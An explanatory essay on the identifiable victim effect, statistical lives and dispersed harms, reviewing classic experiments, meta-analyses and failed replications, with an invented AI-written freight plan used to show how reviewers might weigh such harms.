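# Identified Victims, Statistical Victims and Harm Spread Across Many People

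## What identified victims, statistical victims and dispersed harms are

People often give more to save one known person than to prevent a larger number of deaths among people nobody can name. Economists and psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, along with two related ones: concern may weaken as the number of victims grows, and a harm spread across a whole population may draw little attention even when its total is large. These tendencies are relevant to public budgets, charity, medicine and, more recently, the approval of plans that AI systems write.

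The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known illustration in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", in a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote at the start of *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. A six-year-old girl needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, and so many strangers send money that the post office is "swamped with nickels and dimes". Schelling then imagines a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and preventable deaths will rise by an amount almost too small to see. He expected few people to shed a tear or send money. The example is an anecdote rather than an experiment, and its two cases differ in several ways at once. The girl is one known person who will soon die without help, whereas the hospital patients are an unstated number of strangers who each face a slightly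 higher risk.

Schelling wrote the essay to put a price on safety. Until then, economists had mostly valued a life by the person's earnings, which left a retired person worth nothing, according to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (2013). Schelling asked instead what a lower probability of death is worth "to the people who may die". Economists can observe what people pay for small reductions in their own risk and divide the payment by the reduction. If each resident of a city would pay $5 a year to remove a 1-in-2-million yearly risk of death, the "value of a statistical life" in that city is $10 million.

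A statistical life is a sum of small risks. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air lowers everyone's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000 in a city of one million people, which adds up to two statistical lives saved. The term has caused trouble because the public takes it to mean actual lives, while economists use it to describe risk. The economist Trudy Cameron has proposed replacing it with people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks".

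### Definitions

An identified victim is a particular person already determined to be harmed or at risk, even if nothing else is known about them. A statistical victim is a person whose harm can be predicted from statistics, though nobody can yet say who it will be. In everyday use, "identified" suggests a name and a photograph, so a definition that doesn't require them needs some defence.

Participants who learn a victim's name or age may be responding to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is identified. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) therefore varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In their laboratory study, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost the same sum. Some givers drew the recipient's number from a bag before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Neither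 group ever learned who the recipient was. Drawing the number first raised the average gift from $2.12 to $3.42. This is an instance of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to unidentified ones in equal need.

A dispersed harm is spread across many people, so that each bears a small expected share of the total. There are two kinds, which people may well judge differently. In a dispersed risk, each person faces a small chance of serious harm, as with air pollution. In a dispersed small loss, each person is certain to suffer a minor loss, such as a few minutes' delay.

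### Four variables and a freight plan

Comparisons between victims often confuse four things: whether it is settled who the victim is, how many victims there are, how severe the harm is to each, and how likely each is to suffer it. This invented case separates them. An AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) proposes a freight plan for a city of 4 million people. The plan will almost certainly kill one named resident who lives beside the new depot. Lorry exhaust will raise each resident's yearly risk of death by 1 in 2 million. Heavier traffic will delay each resident by three minutes a day.

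The expected harm of a policy is the sum of each person's probability of suffering it (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021, *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*). For the exhaust, that is 4 million times 1 in 2 million, or an average of 2 deaths a year. If the deaths occur independently, about one year in seven will have none, and about one in seven will have four or more.

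The traffic takes 12 million minutes, or 200,000 hours, from the city's residents each day. Over 365 days, that is 73 million hours, or about 8,300 person-years (a person-year is one person's time, day and night, for a year). Each resident loses about 18 hours a year. The total depends on assumptions that a short summary could easily leave out. For example, if the delay falls only on some 250 working days, the total drops to about 5,700 person-years.

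| | Resident by the depot | Exhaust | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the victim determined? | Yes | No | Yes, everyone |
| Number of victims | 1 | 2 a year, on average | 4 million |
| Severity for each | Death | Death | 3 minutes a day |
| Probability for each | Almost 1 | 1 in 2 million a year | Almost 1 |
| Expected total | About 1 death, once | 2 deaths every year | About 8,300 person-years every year |

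The resident and the exhaust victims suffer the same harm, death, but differ on the other three variables. A person who objects to the plan because of the resident but not because of the exhaust may therefore be responding to determination, to probability, or to both. The number of victims is a reason to object more to the exhaust, and it becomes a stronger reason over time, because the resident dies once while ten years of the plan would bring about 20 expected deaths from exhaust. The resident and the commuters differ only in number and severity. Everybody knows which people will lose the three minutes, so the commuters are not statistical victims, and anonymity can't be the reason if people neglect the traffic.

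Definitions in the literature often combine several variables. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* quotes Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, who define the bias as a greater inclination to help people "identified as those at high risk of great harm". That wording combines determination with high probability and high severity. Stefánsson's own example holds more of the variables constant. One miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue, but the same money could instead cut the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either choice saves about one life in expectation, and in both cases the harm is death. But the trapped miner is already known and faces near-certain death, while each of the others faces a small risk.

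Probability and determination are harder to separate than the rest. Until someone settles who the victim will be, each candidate's probability of being the victim must be below 1. Small and Loewenstein's draw from a bag of numbers comes close to separating the two, because a giver who has drawn a number still doesn't know who holds it. The draw has fixed who the recipient is, but on the giver's evidence each losing student is as likely as before to be that person. Philosophers call this kind of probability epistemic because it depends on the available evidence, even if the facts are already settled.

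The same number of deaths can also mean a different risk for each person, depending on which group one counts. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population with one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Both diseases kill the same number of people, but the risk to a susceptible person is ten times higher in the first case. Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it makes sense to treat the two diseases differently, since an analyst can draw the boundary of the group almost at will. They place identified victims at one end of a continuum that runs from low risks spread over everybody to certain death for every member of a group.

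Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, draws two further distinctions among victims whom nobody can name in advance. The first is whether anyone could name them afterwards. If a lorry from the depot ran over a cyclist, people could name the victim after the accident. Nobody could do so for a death caused by exhaust, because it looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. The second distinction, for such deaths, is whether there is a fact about who would have lived had the city rejected the plan. If there is, but doctors cannot tell who, Żuradzki calls the person unidentifiable. If there is no such fact, Żuradzki speaks of a statistical individual in the strict sense. According to Żuradzki, no experiment had separated these cases. The broader definition of a statistical victim given above covers all of them.

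The other distinction is how accurately people can predict the number of deaths. Suppose the depot also stored a chemical with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of exploding and killing 2,000 residents at random. As with the exhaust, there would be 2 expected deaths a year and a 1-in-2-million risk for each person, but in almost every year nobody would die. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that societies usually take more care to prevent deaths whose number they can predict fairly accurately than deaths like those from the explosion.

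### Noticing a harm and giving it weight

A person making a decision may fail to notice a harm, or may notice it and give it little weight. Banzhaf's history describes a case in which the two are easy to confuse. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, a research group working for the US Air Force, finished computing the best mix of bombers and atomic bombs for a first strike on the Soviet Union. Its model compared more than 400,000 configurations to find the one that would do the most damage within a fixed budget of dollars and fissile material. The result was a large fleet of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. RAND's analysts had given the crews' lives a weight of zero in the objective because they saw no way to quantify them.

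Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's analysts had understood that losses would be high, but a reader who saw only the recommended fleet and its damage figures could not have told whether they had forgotten the crews or judged them expendable. Edward Barlow, who led the next RAND study, warned that factors analysts can't yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration".

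Deciding how much weight to give the crews' lives was a separate problem. The RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed asking how much equipment the Air Force would sacrifice to save an airman. Even if training a replacement cost $10,000, commanders might prefer losing $15,000 of equipment to losing the man. Other RAND economists preferred to show the generals how much money each plan would cost and how many lives would be lost, and let them choose. This method sets no weight on lives in advance, but it ensures that the person choosing sees how many people would die.

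The freight plan raises the same difficulty for its reviewer, who must approve, change or reject it, usually from a summary. A reviewer who approves the plan without mentioning the exhaust may have read a summary that left it out. The summary may instead have given the risk as 1 in 2 million, which the reviewer treated as zero. Or the reviewer may have worked out the two deaths a year, counted them in full and found the benefits of cheaper freight larger. These cases lead to the same decision but need different remedies, since a fuller summary helps only if the reviewer missed the harm. Small and Loewenstein's students all knew that someone had lost $10, so the experiment measures how much weight people give a loss, not whether they notice it. Whether small dispersed harms deserve less weight is a moral dispute that the arithmetic above does not settle.

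A figure such as 1 in 2 million means little by itself. Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which a person judges two or more side by side. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review studies in which preferences reverse between the two types of evaluation. In one, participants set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had a 4.9. Participants who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 against $31,200. Among participants who saw only one, the candidate with the higher grades received higher offers, $32,700 against $26,800.

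Hsee and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily a person can judge each attribute alone. Students know whether a 4.9 is good, but they can't tell whether 70 programs is many until they see the 10. An attribute that is hard to judge alone counts for little in separate evaluation and gains influence when people can compare it with something. A reviewer can judge the death of the resident by the depot without a comparison, but may badly need one to judge a 1-in-2-million risk, and has none when seeing a single plan at a time.

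### Reading the experiments

Studies of these effects often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory study, the averages differ by $1.30 and the standard deviation, pooled across the groups, is about $2.19, so d is about 0.59. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Other papers report r, a correlation between −1 and 1, whose square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. For groups of equal size, a d of 0.59 corresponds to an r of about 0.28, so the timing of the draw is associated with roughly 8 per cent of the variation in gifts.

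That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 76 students, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.05. A meta-analysis narrows such intervals by averaging the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Small and Loewenstein's second experiment, with 234 people and a housing charity, gives a d of about 0.26. Combining the two estimates this way gives about 0.34, much closer to the larger study's result.

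The average is only as reliable as the set of studies behind it. Publication bias arises when journals and researchers publish positive findings and leave null results unpublished. It inflates the published results of small studies most. An experiment with 20 people in each group reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only if the observed effect size, d, is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.2 and only significant results appear in journals, every published experiment of this size will show an effect at least three times the true one, and a meta-analysis of them will overstate it too.

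Preregistration is the main defence. Researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis in a public registry before they collect any data. Readers can then check the published analysis against the plan and find out about studies that were never published in a journal.

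## Whether people help a known victim more than an unknown one

Jenni and Loewenstein proposed four differences that might lead people to give more to Schelling's six-year-old girl than to the hospital patients, and tested them in what they believed was the first systematic study of the effect.

### Four candidate explanations

People may help a known victim more because the victim is more vivid to them. Newspapers and television show an identified victim's face and interview the parents, and the audience may come to feel that it knows the person. Certainty may also matter. An identified victim will almost surely die without help, whereas statistical deaths remain a matter of chance, and people often treat a certain loss as worse than a gamble with the same average loss. For example, most would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure.

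Another possible explanation, though a less obvious one, is the share of the reference group that a rescue would save. The reference group is the people whom the decision maker sees as exposed to the danger. If air crashes kill 120 people in a year, they kill 120 of the millions who fly. After a single crash that kills all 120 people aboard, the same number of deaths is 120 out of 120. An identified victim is a group of one, so saving that person saves the whole group. The last possible explanation is timing. People usually decide about identified victims after an accident or a diagnosis (ex post) and about statistical victims beforehand (ex ante), and blame is more pressing once something has gone wrong.

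These factors overlap. Anyone who is certain to die, for instance, also makes up the whole of a reference group. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore couldn't vary all four independently. They wrote pairs of short cases that differed in one factor and otherwise matched as far as logic allowed. In their first study, 86 people, most of them students, rated the importance of every case on a five-point scale, with unrelated questions between the two cases in each pair. Another 41 saw each pair side by side and chose the more important case or said they were equal. The table shows how many people favoured the case that each explanation predicts, how many favoured the other, and how many treated the two as equal.

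| Explanation | Predicted favourite, and the case against it | Rated apart | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary on her way to see her parents, against an injured "person" | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from contaminated yoghurt, against a 1 per cent risk to each of 1,000 buyers | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Share of the group | 25 of the 25 deaths at one road interchange, against 25 of 50,000 on all roads | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
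| Timing | Finding someone already exposed to a lethal pesticide, against someone about to be | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

Most people treated most pairs as equal. Only the share of the group produced a clear preference in both formats. The raters' preference on certainty largely disappeared among people who saw the two cases together, and Jenni and Loewenstein inferred that certainty sways people without their intending it. They also noticed that the certainty pair was flawed, because a food company is easier to blame for contamination than for an allergic reaction. On timing, the raters thought it more important to prevent the exposure than to treat it, the reverse of the prediction. That pair was also flawed, because the authorities could prevent the exposure at no cost by leaving the field unsprayed.

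In the second study, 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport each read one case of each kind. Jenni and Loewenstein first checked that the identifiable victim effect appeared. Each person imagined running a hospital with little money. Some imagined refusing an expensive treatment that had a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a child with acute lead poisoning. Others imagined refusing to screen every child in the community, where there was a 0.1 per cent chance that any child would meet a fatal dose. In both versions a child then died, and people expected to feel more responsible when the child was the one they had refused to treat. The question was about guilt over a refusal, so the answers don't show how much anyone would have spent.

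A more elaborate test also found no evidence that a vivid description increases support for helping a victim. Readers saw a news story about a person trapped in a parking garage after an earthquake, and said how strongly they would support closing the highway beside it, because traffic vibration might cause further collapse. The closure would add an hour and a half to commuters' journeys. The scenario sets an identified victim against a small loss spread across many people, but the researchers varied only the description of the victim. Readers who learned the victim's age, job and family gave no more support than readers who learned only the victim's sex, and a photograph didn't increase support either. Those who saw the photograph said they cared least, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

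People again gave a project higher priority when the deaths it addressed were a larger share of the group described. The project would add barriers and a footbridge at one Pittsburgh intersection, where two pedestrians died each year. Some people read that these were 2 of the 4 deaths at the intersection, others that they were 2 of 112 in the region or 2 of 1,700 in the state. Relative to each person's average rating, the project's priority was 0.66 higher in the first version, 0.19 higher in the second and 0.25 lower in the third. The p value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the description had no effect, was just under 0.06, narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05. Certainty and timing had no reliable effect.

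Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely due to the size of the reference group. The evidence for this is weak, because one of their two results is marginal, and they conceded that a programme which saves 25 people out of 25 may simply sound more effective, or better value, than one which saves 25 out of 50,000. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues have since rerun two experiments on a related effect, psychophysical numbing, but they used other researchers' cases, not Jenni and Loewenstein's. If the explanation is right, whoever describes a harm can change how much weight people give it by choosing the reference group. For example, if 1 per cent of the residents in the freight plan's city die each year, the 2 deaths caused by exhaust can be described as 2 of the city's 40,000 deaths or as 2 of the 2 deaths that the plan's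 lorries cause.

### Choosing the recipient before asking for money

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the reference group was the full explanation. In their experiment with the bag of numbers, every giver faced the same set of possible recipients, so the size of the group can't explain why drawing first raised the average gift. The rise came mainly from larger gifts. Of those who had already drawn a number, 46 per cent gave half their money or more, against 19 per cent of those who hadn't, while the proportion who gave nothing differed little (15 and 19 per cent).

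This result seems to contradict the null result for timing, but Jenni and Loewenstein never varied whether the victim had already been determined. One particular person was in danger in both versions of their pesticide pair, and the versions differed only in whether the exposure had happened yet.

In the bag experiment, Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions of ten students to one version or the other, rather than assigning each student separately. Students in the same session shared a room, a day and an experimenter, so the 76 observations are not fully independent. The confidence interval given earlier treats them as independent and is probably too narrow.

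Their second experiment randomised individuals. At the airport and in shopping centres around Pittsburgh, 234 people filled in an unrelated survey for $5. Each then received a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, with short descriptions of four real families on its waiting list. One version of the letter said the charity "has already decided" which family was in most need and would get the next house. The other said it "will decide". Neither version revealed the choice. When the charity had already chosen, people gave an average of $2.93 in real money, against $2.33 when it hadn't, and 69.5 per cent gave something, against 56.9 per cent. The p value was 0.05, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

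To check whether a charity that has already chosen a family seems better organised, or its family needier, Small and Loewenstein showed the two letters to 42 other students. The students rated the charity's reliability and the family's need almost identically whichever letter they read. They also reported the same sympathy for the family and sense of responsibility for it. Small and Loewenstein acknowledged that these answers did not support their idea that a chosen victim arouses more feeling because it is easier to imagine, but they thought people might feel less when no money was at stake.

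### Rokia, and one child against eight

Charities usually show donors a recipient's face, which goes further than telling them that a recipient has been chosen. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006; in print 2007) tested this kind of appeal in four experiments. An experimenter at a university in Pennsylvania paid people $5 in one-dollar notes for a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for any gift. One version of the letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and included her photograph. The other gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food.

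Study 1 had 121 participants, half of whom first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. The lesson contrasted the $700,000 that strangers sent for "Baby Jessica", a toddler trapped in a well in Texas, with the weak reaction to statistics on children who die in car accidents. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading Rokia's letter and $1.17 after reading the figures. With it, they gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people more consistent, but by reducing gifts to Rokia, which lowered the total.

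The researchers then worried that "more to identifiable victims" might have sounded like "too much". In Study 2, 99 people read a lesson, which for half of them described the same gap as "less" to statistical victims. The wording made no reliable difference, and all four groups gave between $1.00 and $1.43. Study 3 dropped the lesson. Among 159 people, Rokia's story alone brought in $2.38, the figures alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43. Showing them together, an early instance of joint evaluation, reduced giving compared with the story alone. In Study 4, 165 people first did either arithmetic problems or an exercise in naming their feelings. Those who named their feelings and then read about Rokia gave $2.34, while the other three groups averaged between $1.19 and $1.54.

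Small and colleagues explain this pattern by two modes of thought. A single child evokes sympathy quickly, and deliberate reasoning can suppress that sympathy, but reasoning about millions of strangers doesn't create any. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," they write. They add that a charity's poster child may still do good if it raises money that people would otherwise have kept, even though the money doesn't go where it would save the most lives.

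This account has two weaknesses. The letters differ in almost every respect, including the number of victims, the country, the photograph and the destination of the money. A donor could reasonably think that $3 will change something for Rokia and nothing for 11 million people, and Small and colleagues accepted that this may have contributed to the difference in gifts. The evidence on feelings is also weak. In Study 1, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and the ratings did not differ reliably between Rokia's letter and the figures. The researchers pointed out that feelings predicted gifts better among those who read Rokia's letter without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). But each group had only about 30 people, and differences of that size between such small groups often arise by chance.

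Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated two of the things that the Rokia letters mix together, namely the details about a victim and the number of victims. In their first study, 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight sick children who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and it would save all of them or none, which kept the share of the group constant. The students said how much they would give. These are the average amounts, in shekels:

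| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the child or children | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

The eight children received about the same amount whatever the students knew about them. The single child's average varied a great deal, but it was reliably higher than that of the child without details only when there was a photograph. This pattern is called the singularity effect. The averages are noisy because each comes from only about 30 students and individual pledges varied widely, with a standard deviation of 123 shekels in one group. The dip for a child whose age alone was known is hard to explain except as noise.

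Kogut and Ritov proposed that distress causes the singularity effect. In Study 2, they compared no details with full details and asked 112 students to rate their feelings on a seven-point scale. Distress was highest for a single child with a photograph, at 5.3, compared with 4.0 for a single child without details and 4.4 for a group of eight children, with or without details. Students who reported more distress pledged more (a correlation of 0.30), but reported sympathy and compassion did not predict pledges. After they adjusted for distress, the singularity effect weakened and its p value rose from 0.009 to 0.077. They concluded that distress explains at least part of the effect.

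That inference is uncertain because the students rated their distress after naming a sum, and someone who has just pledged a lot may report feelings to match. In Study 3, 78 students rated their feelings first and then decided how much real money to put in an envelope for an Israeli organisation that helps children with cancer. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight, and again reported more distress over the single child. Every child in Study 3 had a name and a photograph, so the study shows that the number of children affected real donations but doesn't test whether identifying details matter.

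Kogut and Ritov also suggested why the 1997 studies found no effect of vividness. Participants in those studies judged several victims in a row, which may have led them to treat each one as a member of a group, and details make little difference for groups. Kogut and Ritov warned that other victims might not produce the effect they found, because their own were attractive young children from the students' own society.

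The "unidentified" child in Kogut and Ritov's experiments was still a particular patient in a particular hospital. Under the definition used here, that child is an identified victim, because who will die is already settled. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of adding a name and a face to an identified victim. Small and Loewenstein's experiments measure the effect of having already determined who the victim is, and the Rokia experiments measure both effects combined with the effect of helping one person rather than millions. Reviews of the field usually count all of these as the same effect.

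### Pooled results and publication bias

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 effects in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. In the Rokia experiments, where gifts had a standard deviation of around $2, an effect of that size would be a difference of about 20 cents out of $5. The original gap was $1.66, a d of nearly 0.9. The effect seemed most reliable for requests for money and for a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. Rokia's letter largely fits that description.

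If the true effect is that small, the early experiments were unlikely to detect it. A study with 30 people in each group would detect a d of 0.1 about one time in fifteen, and an 80 per cent chance would require roughly 1,600 people in each group. The many small studies that reported large, significant effects are a sign of publication bias.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's set of studies with a method that corrects for publication bias. The method fits many statistical models, with and without a real effect and with and without publication bias, then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predict the data better. Maier and colleagues found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the corrected average correlation was 0.002. The data were about 15 times more likely if there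 was no effect than if there was one (a Bayes factor of 14.93).

The corrected figure is an average that counts every model without an effect as exactly zero. If someone starts out thinking an effect and no effect equally likely, a Bayes factor of 15 gives the no-effect models about 94 per cent of the weight, so the average must be close to zero whatever the other models estimate. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, criticises this method in general, without discussing this case. It adds that when results vary a lot between studies, an average near zero can hide situations in which the effect is real.

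Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the three studies in the set with the most statistical power all found almost no effect, even without any correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.02, which excludes even Lee and Feeley's modest average. This result is better evidence against a general effect than the corrected figure, because it doesn't depend on a choice of statistical model.

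### New experiments

Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered version of the Rokia experiment, covering both the lesson and the combined presentation from Studies 1 and 3. Participants stated hypothetical donations instead of giving cash. Identification accounted for none of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the original Study 1. Because there was no effect for the lesson to remove, the result also undermines the best-known practical conclusion of the 2007 paper, that teaching people about the bias makes them less generous.

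Majumder and colleagues retested Kogut and Ritov's Study 2 with a preregistered analysis. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,835 after exclusions they had specified in advance. Four of their eight groups matched the original design and had 930 people in total, about eight times the original 112. The other four groups read about children described as American or Russian. Each person imagined having earned $5 and chose how much of it to give, in whole dollars. The table compares their results with the originals.

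| | One child, with details | One child, without | Eight children, with details | Eight children, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov: pledge in shekels | 52.9 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Kogut and Ritov: distress, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Majumder and colleagues: pledge in dollars | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.70 |
| Majumder and colleagues: distress, out of 7 | 5.03 | 5.04 | 4.94 | 4.98 |

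Identifying details such as a name and a face did not change how much people pledged, and neither did the number of children or the combination of the two. None of these changed distress either, which had been proposed as the cause of the effect. People who reported more distress did pledge more, and the correlation of 0.59 was about twice the original.

The two retests show that the famous effects were far too large, but they don't rule out a small one. For a single child, Majumder and colleagues put the original effect of identification at a d of 0.62. Kogut and Ritov analysed the logarithms of the pledges, which reduce the influence of a few very large sums, and the raw pledges give a d of only about 0.26. The new estimate is −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13. That excludes both versions of the original, but not a d of 0.1, the average in Lee and Feeley's review. The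 new Rokia experiment doesn't exclude an effect of that size either, because its upper limit of 0.3 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.055. The evidence against a small effect comes from the studies with thousands of participants.

Majumder and colleagues still saw something odd in their null result. If people pledge the same amount for one dying child as for eight, they are ignoring seven lives. A reader could take the equal amounts in the table as evidence of a different failing, insensitivity to the number of victims.

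### Objections to the failed replications

The most common objection is that hypothetical donations may not reveal the pull of a real child, because people give up nothing. This has little force against Majumder and colleagues, because the study they retested was hypothetical too. It matters more for the Rokia experiment, where the original participants gave up real money. Kogut and Ritov also found with real contributions, in Study 3 and in a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), that one identified child receives more than a group. But the effect isn't always stronger with real money. In a table of mixed findings, Majumder and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moche and others in which a Swedish sample showed a singularity effect in stated willingness to give but none in actual donations.

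The answer scale was another possible problem. Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum, while the Americans could go no higher than $5, and in one group 36 per cent chose the maximum. A ceiling like that shrinks differences, but people still pledged about a quarter of a standard deviation less for children described as Russian than for those described as American. The original effect of a name and face was 0.62 standard deviations, more than twice as large, and should have shown up on the same scale.

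Americans doing paid online tasks in 2019 may also react differently from Israeli students in about 2004. Majumder and colleagues reply that Mechanical Turk samples usually give results close to those of representative American samples, and that an effect confined to one kind of participant would have little general importance. They still recommend repeating the study with Israeli students.

Field experiments with a charity's actual donors avoid the problems of hypothetical money and inattentive online participants. The clearest case is Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, which is among the studies in Lee and Feeley's review. In this natural field experiment, one in which people don't know they are taking part, a charity wrote to more than 25,000 past donors about either one identified victim or statistical victims. The letter about the single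 victim did not bring in significantly more. Past donors already give without seeing a particular face, though, and a photograph might do more to win over people who have never given.

A field experiment with other letters can't settle the complaint about the photographs that Majumder and colleagues used. Majumder and colleagues asked Kogut and Ritov for the original pictures. Kogut and Ritov sent them, but warned that the files were distorted and advised using new ones. Critics could blame a failure on bad photographs if the replicators kept the old ones, or on changed materials if they replaced them. The replicators kept the old ones. In the original research, only a photograph had reliably raised gifts to a single child, so the distortion weakened the feature being tested. This is the best reason to think that the retest was not entirely fair, and only a new experiment with clear pictures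 could answer it. The replicators also replaced the Israeli names with common American ones, which seems harmless because the purpose was to present children from the participants' own country.

Studies that used other materials give the objection limited support. Majumder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an image had no significant effect on donations, and a 2023 experiment in which a photograph raised them, but not in the way the singularity effect predicts. They also list three experiments by Moche and Västfjäll (2021), with 1,508 participants from several countries, in which identification had no overall effect on any measure, and report that Vu and colleagues (2023) found no effect of identification on altruism. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tested identification and singularity again in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*.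 According to Majumder and colleagues, that paper found that the identifiable victim effect depends on context and is much weaker than psychologists first thought. These teams did not all use the same children, scales or countries, so a single set of bad photographs can't explain the general pattern.

### Early results without a retest

FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. The atlas lists one attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues, and one to replicate Kogut and Ritov's paper, by Majumder and colleagues, and marks both as failed. It has no entry from 2025 or 2026 for either paper, and no record of anyone repeating the new Rokia experiment or the new test of one child against eight. FORRT cautions that a missing record shows only that the atlas has not indexed an attempt. Both teams included the psychologist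 Gilad Feldman, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would provide more independent evidence.

Several of the early experiments remain unchallenged because nobody appears to have tried to replicate them. The retest of the Rokia studies left out Study 4, which used an arithmetic exercise and a feelings exercise. Majumder and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that added age, name and photograph step by step, or the comparison that used real shekels. Jenni and Loewenstein's finding about the share of the reference group rests on their two studies and related work from the same year.

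The most important gap in the evidence concerns Small and Loewenstein's experiments with the bag of numbers and the housing charity, the only ones described here that vary only whether the victim has been determined. The failed replications don't test this, because they compare children who are all already ill, or one girl with millions of people. In the freight plan, the resident by the depot and the victims of the exhaust differ in this way, among others. The evidence that this difference alone changes what people will do comes from 310 people in Pittsburgh, with p values of 0.02 and 0.05. A preregistered repeat would be cheap, and Small and Loewenstein published the full wording of both the instructions and the letter. If the true effect is the combined d of 0.34 calculated earlier, about 140 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true effect is half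 that size, each group would need about 550.

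## Whether concern shrinks as the number of victims grows

Majumder and colleagues found that people pledged as much for one dying child as for eight. That result could have meant several things, and writers on the subject often confuse three claims about how concern responds to numbers. Diminishing sensitivity means that each additional victim adds less concern than the one before, although the total keeps rising. Psychophysical numbing means that saving a fixed number of people seems less valuable when more people are at risk. Compassion fade, the strongest claim, means that total sympathy or help falls as victims are added, perhaps starting with the second.

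### The shapes of the curves

The formula v(N) = N^β can describe most of these patterns, where N is the number of victims, v is the total concern they arouse and the exponent β determines how concern changes with N. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used a similar formula for sensory perception. In some studies, perceived brightness has an exponent of 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. The table applies the formula to victims, with concern for one victim set at 1.

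| Shape of the curve | Formula | 2 victims | 100 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (every life counts equally) | N | 2 | 100 |
| Rises steeply, then flattens (diminishing sensitivity) | N^0.5 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Flat (the number makes no difference) | N^0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest at one victim, then sinks (compassion fade) | N^−0.2 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Bends upwards (large losses count extra) | N^1.2 | 2.3 | 251 |

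Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, sketches all of these except the flat line. Slovic presents the straight line and the upward bend as defensible ways to value lives, the upward bend because a very large loss can threaten the survival of a whole community. The other two curves describe how Slovic thinks people actually respond. Slovic draws the sinking curve without a formula, so the exponent of −0.2 is only an illustration.

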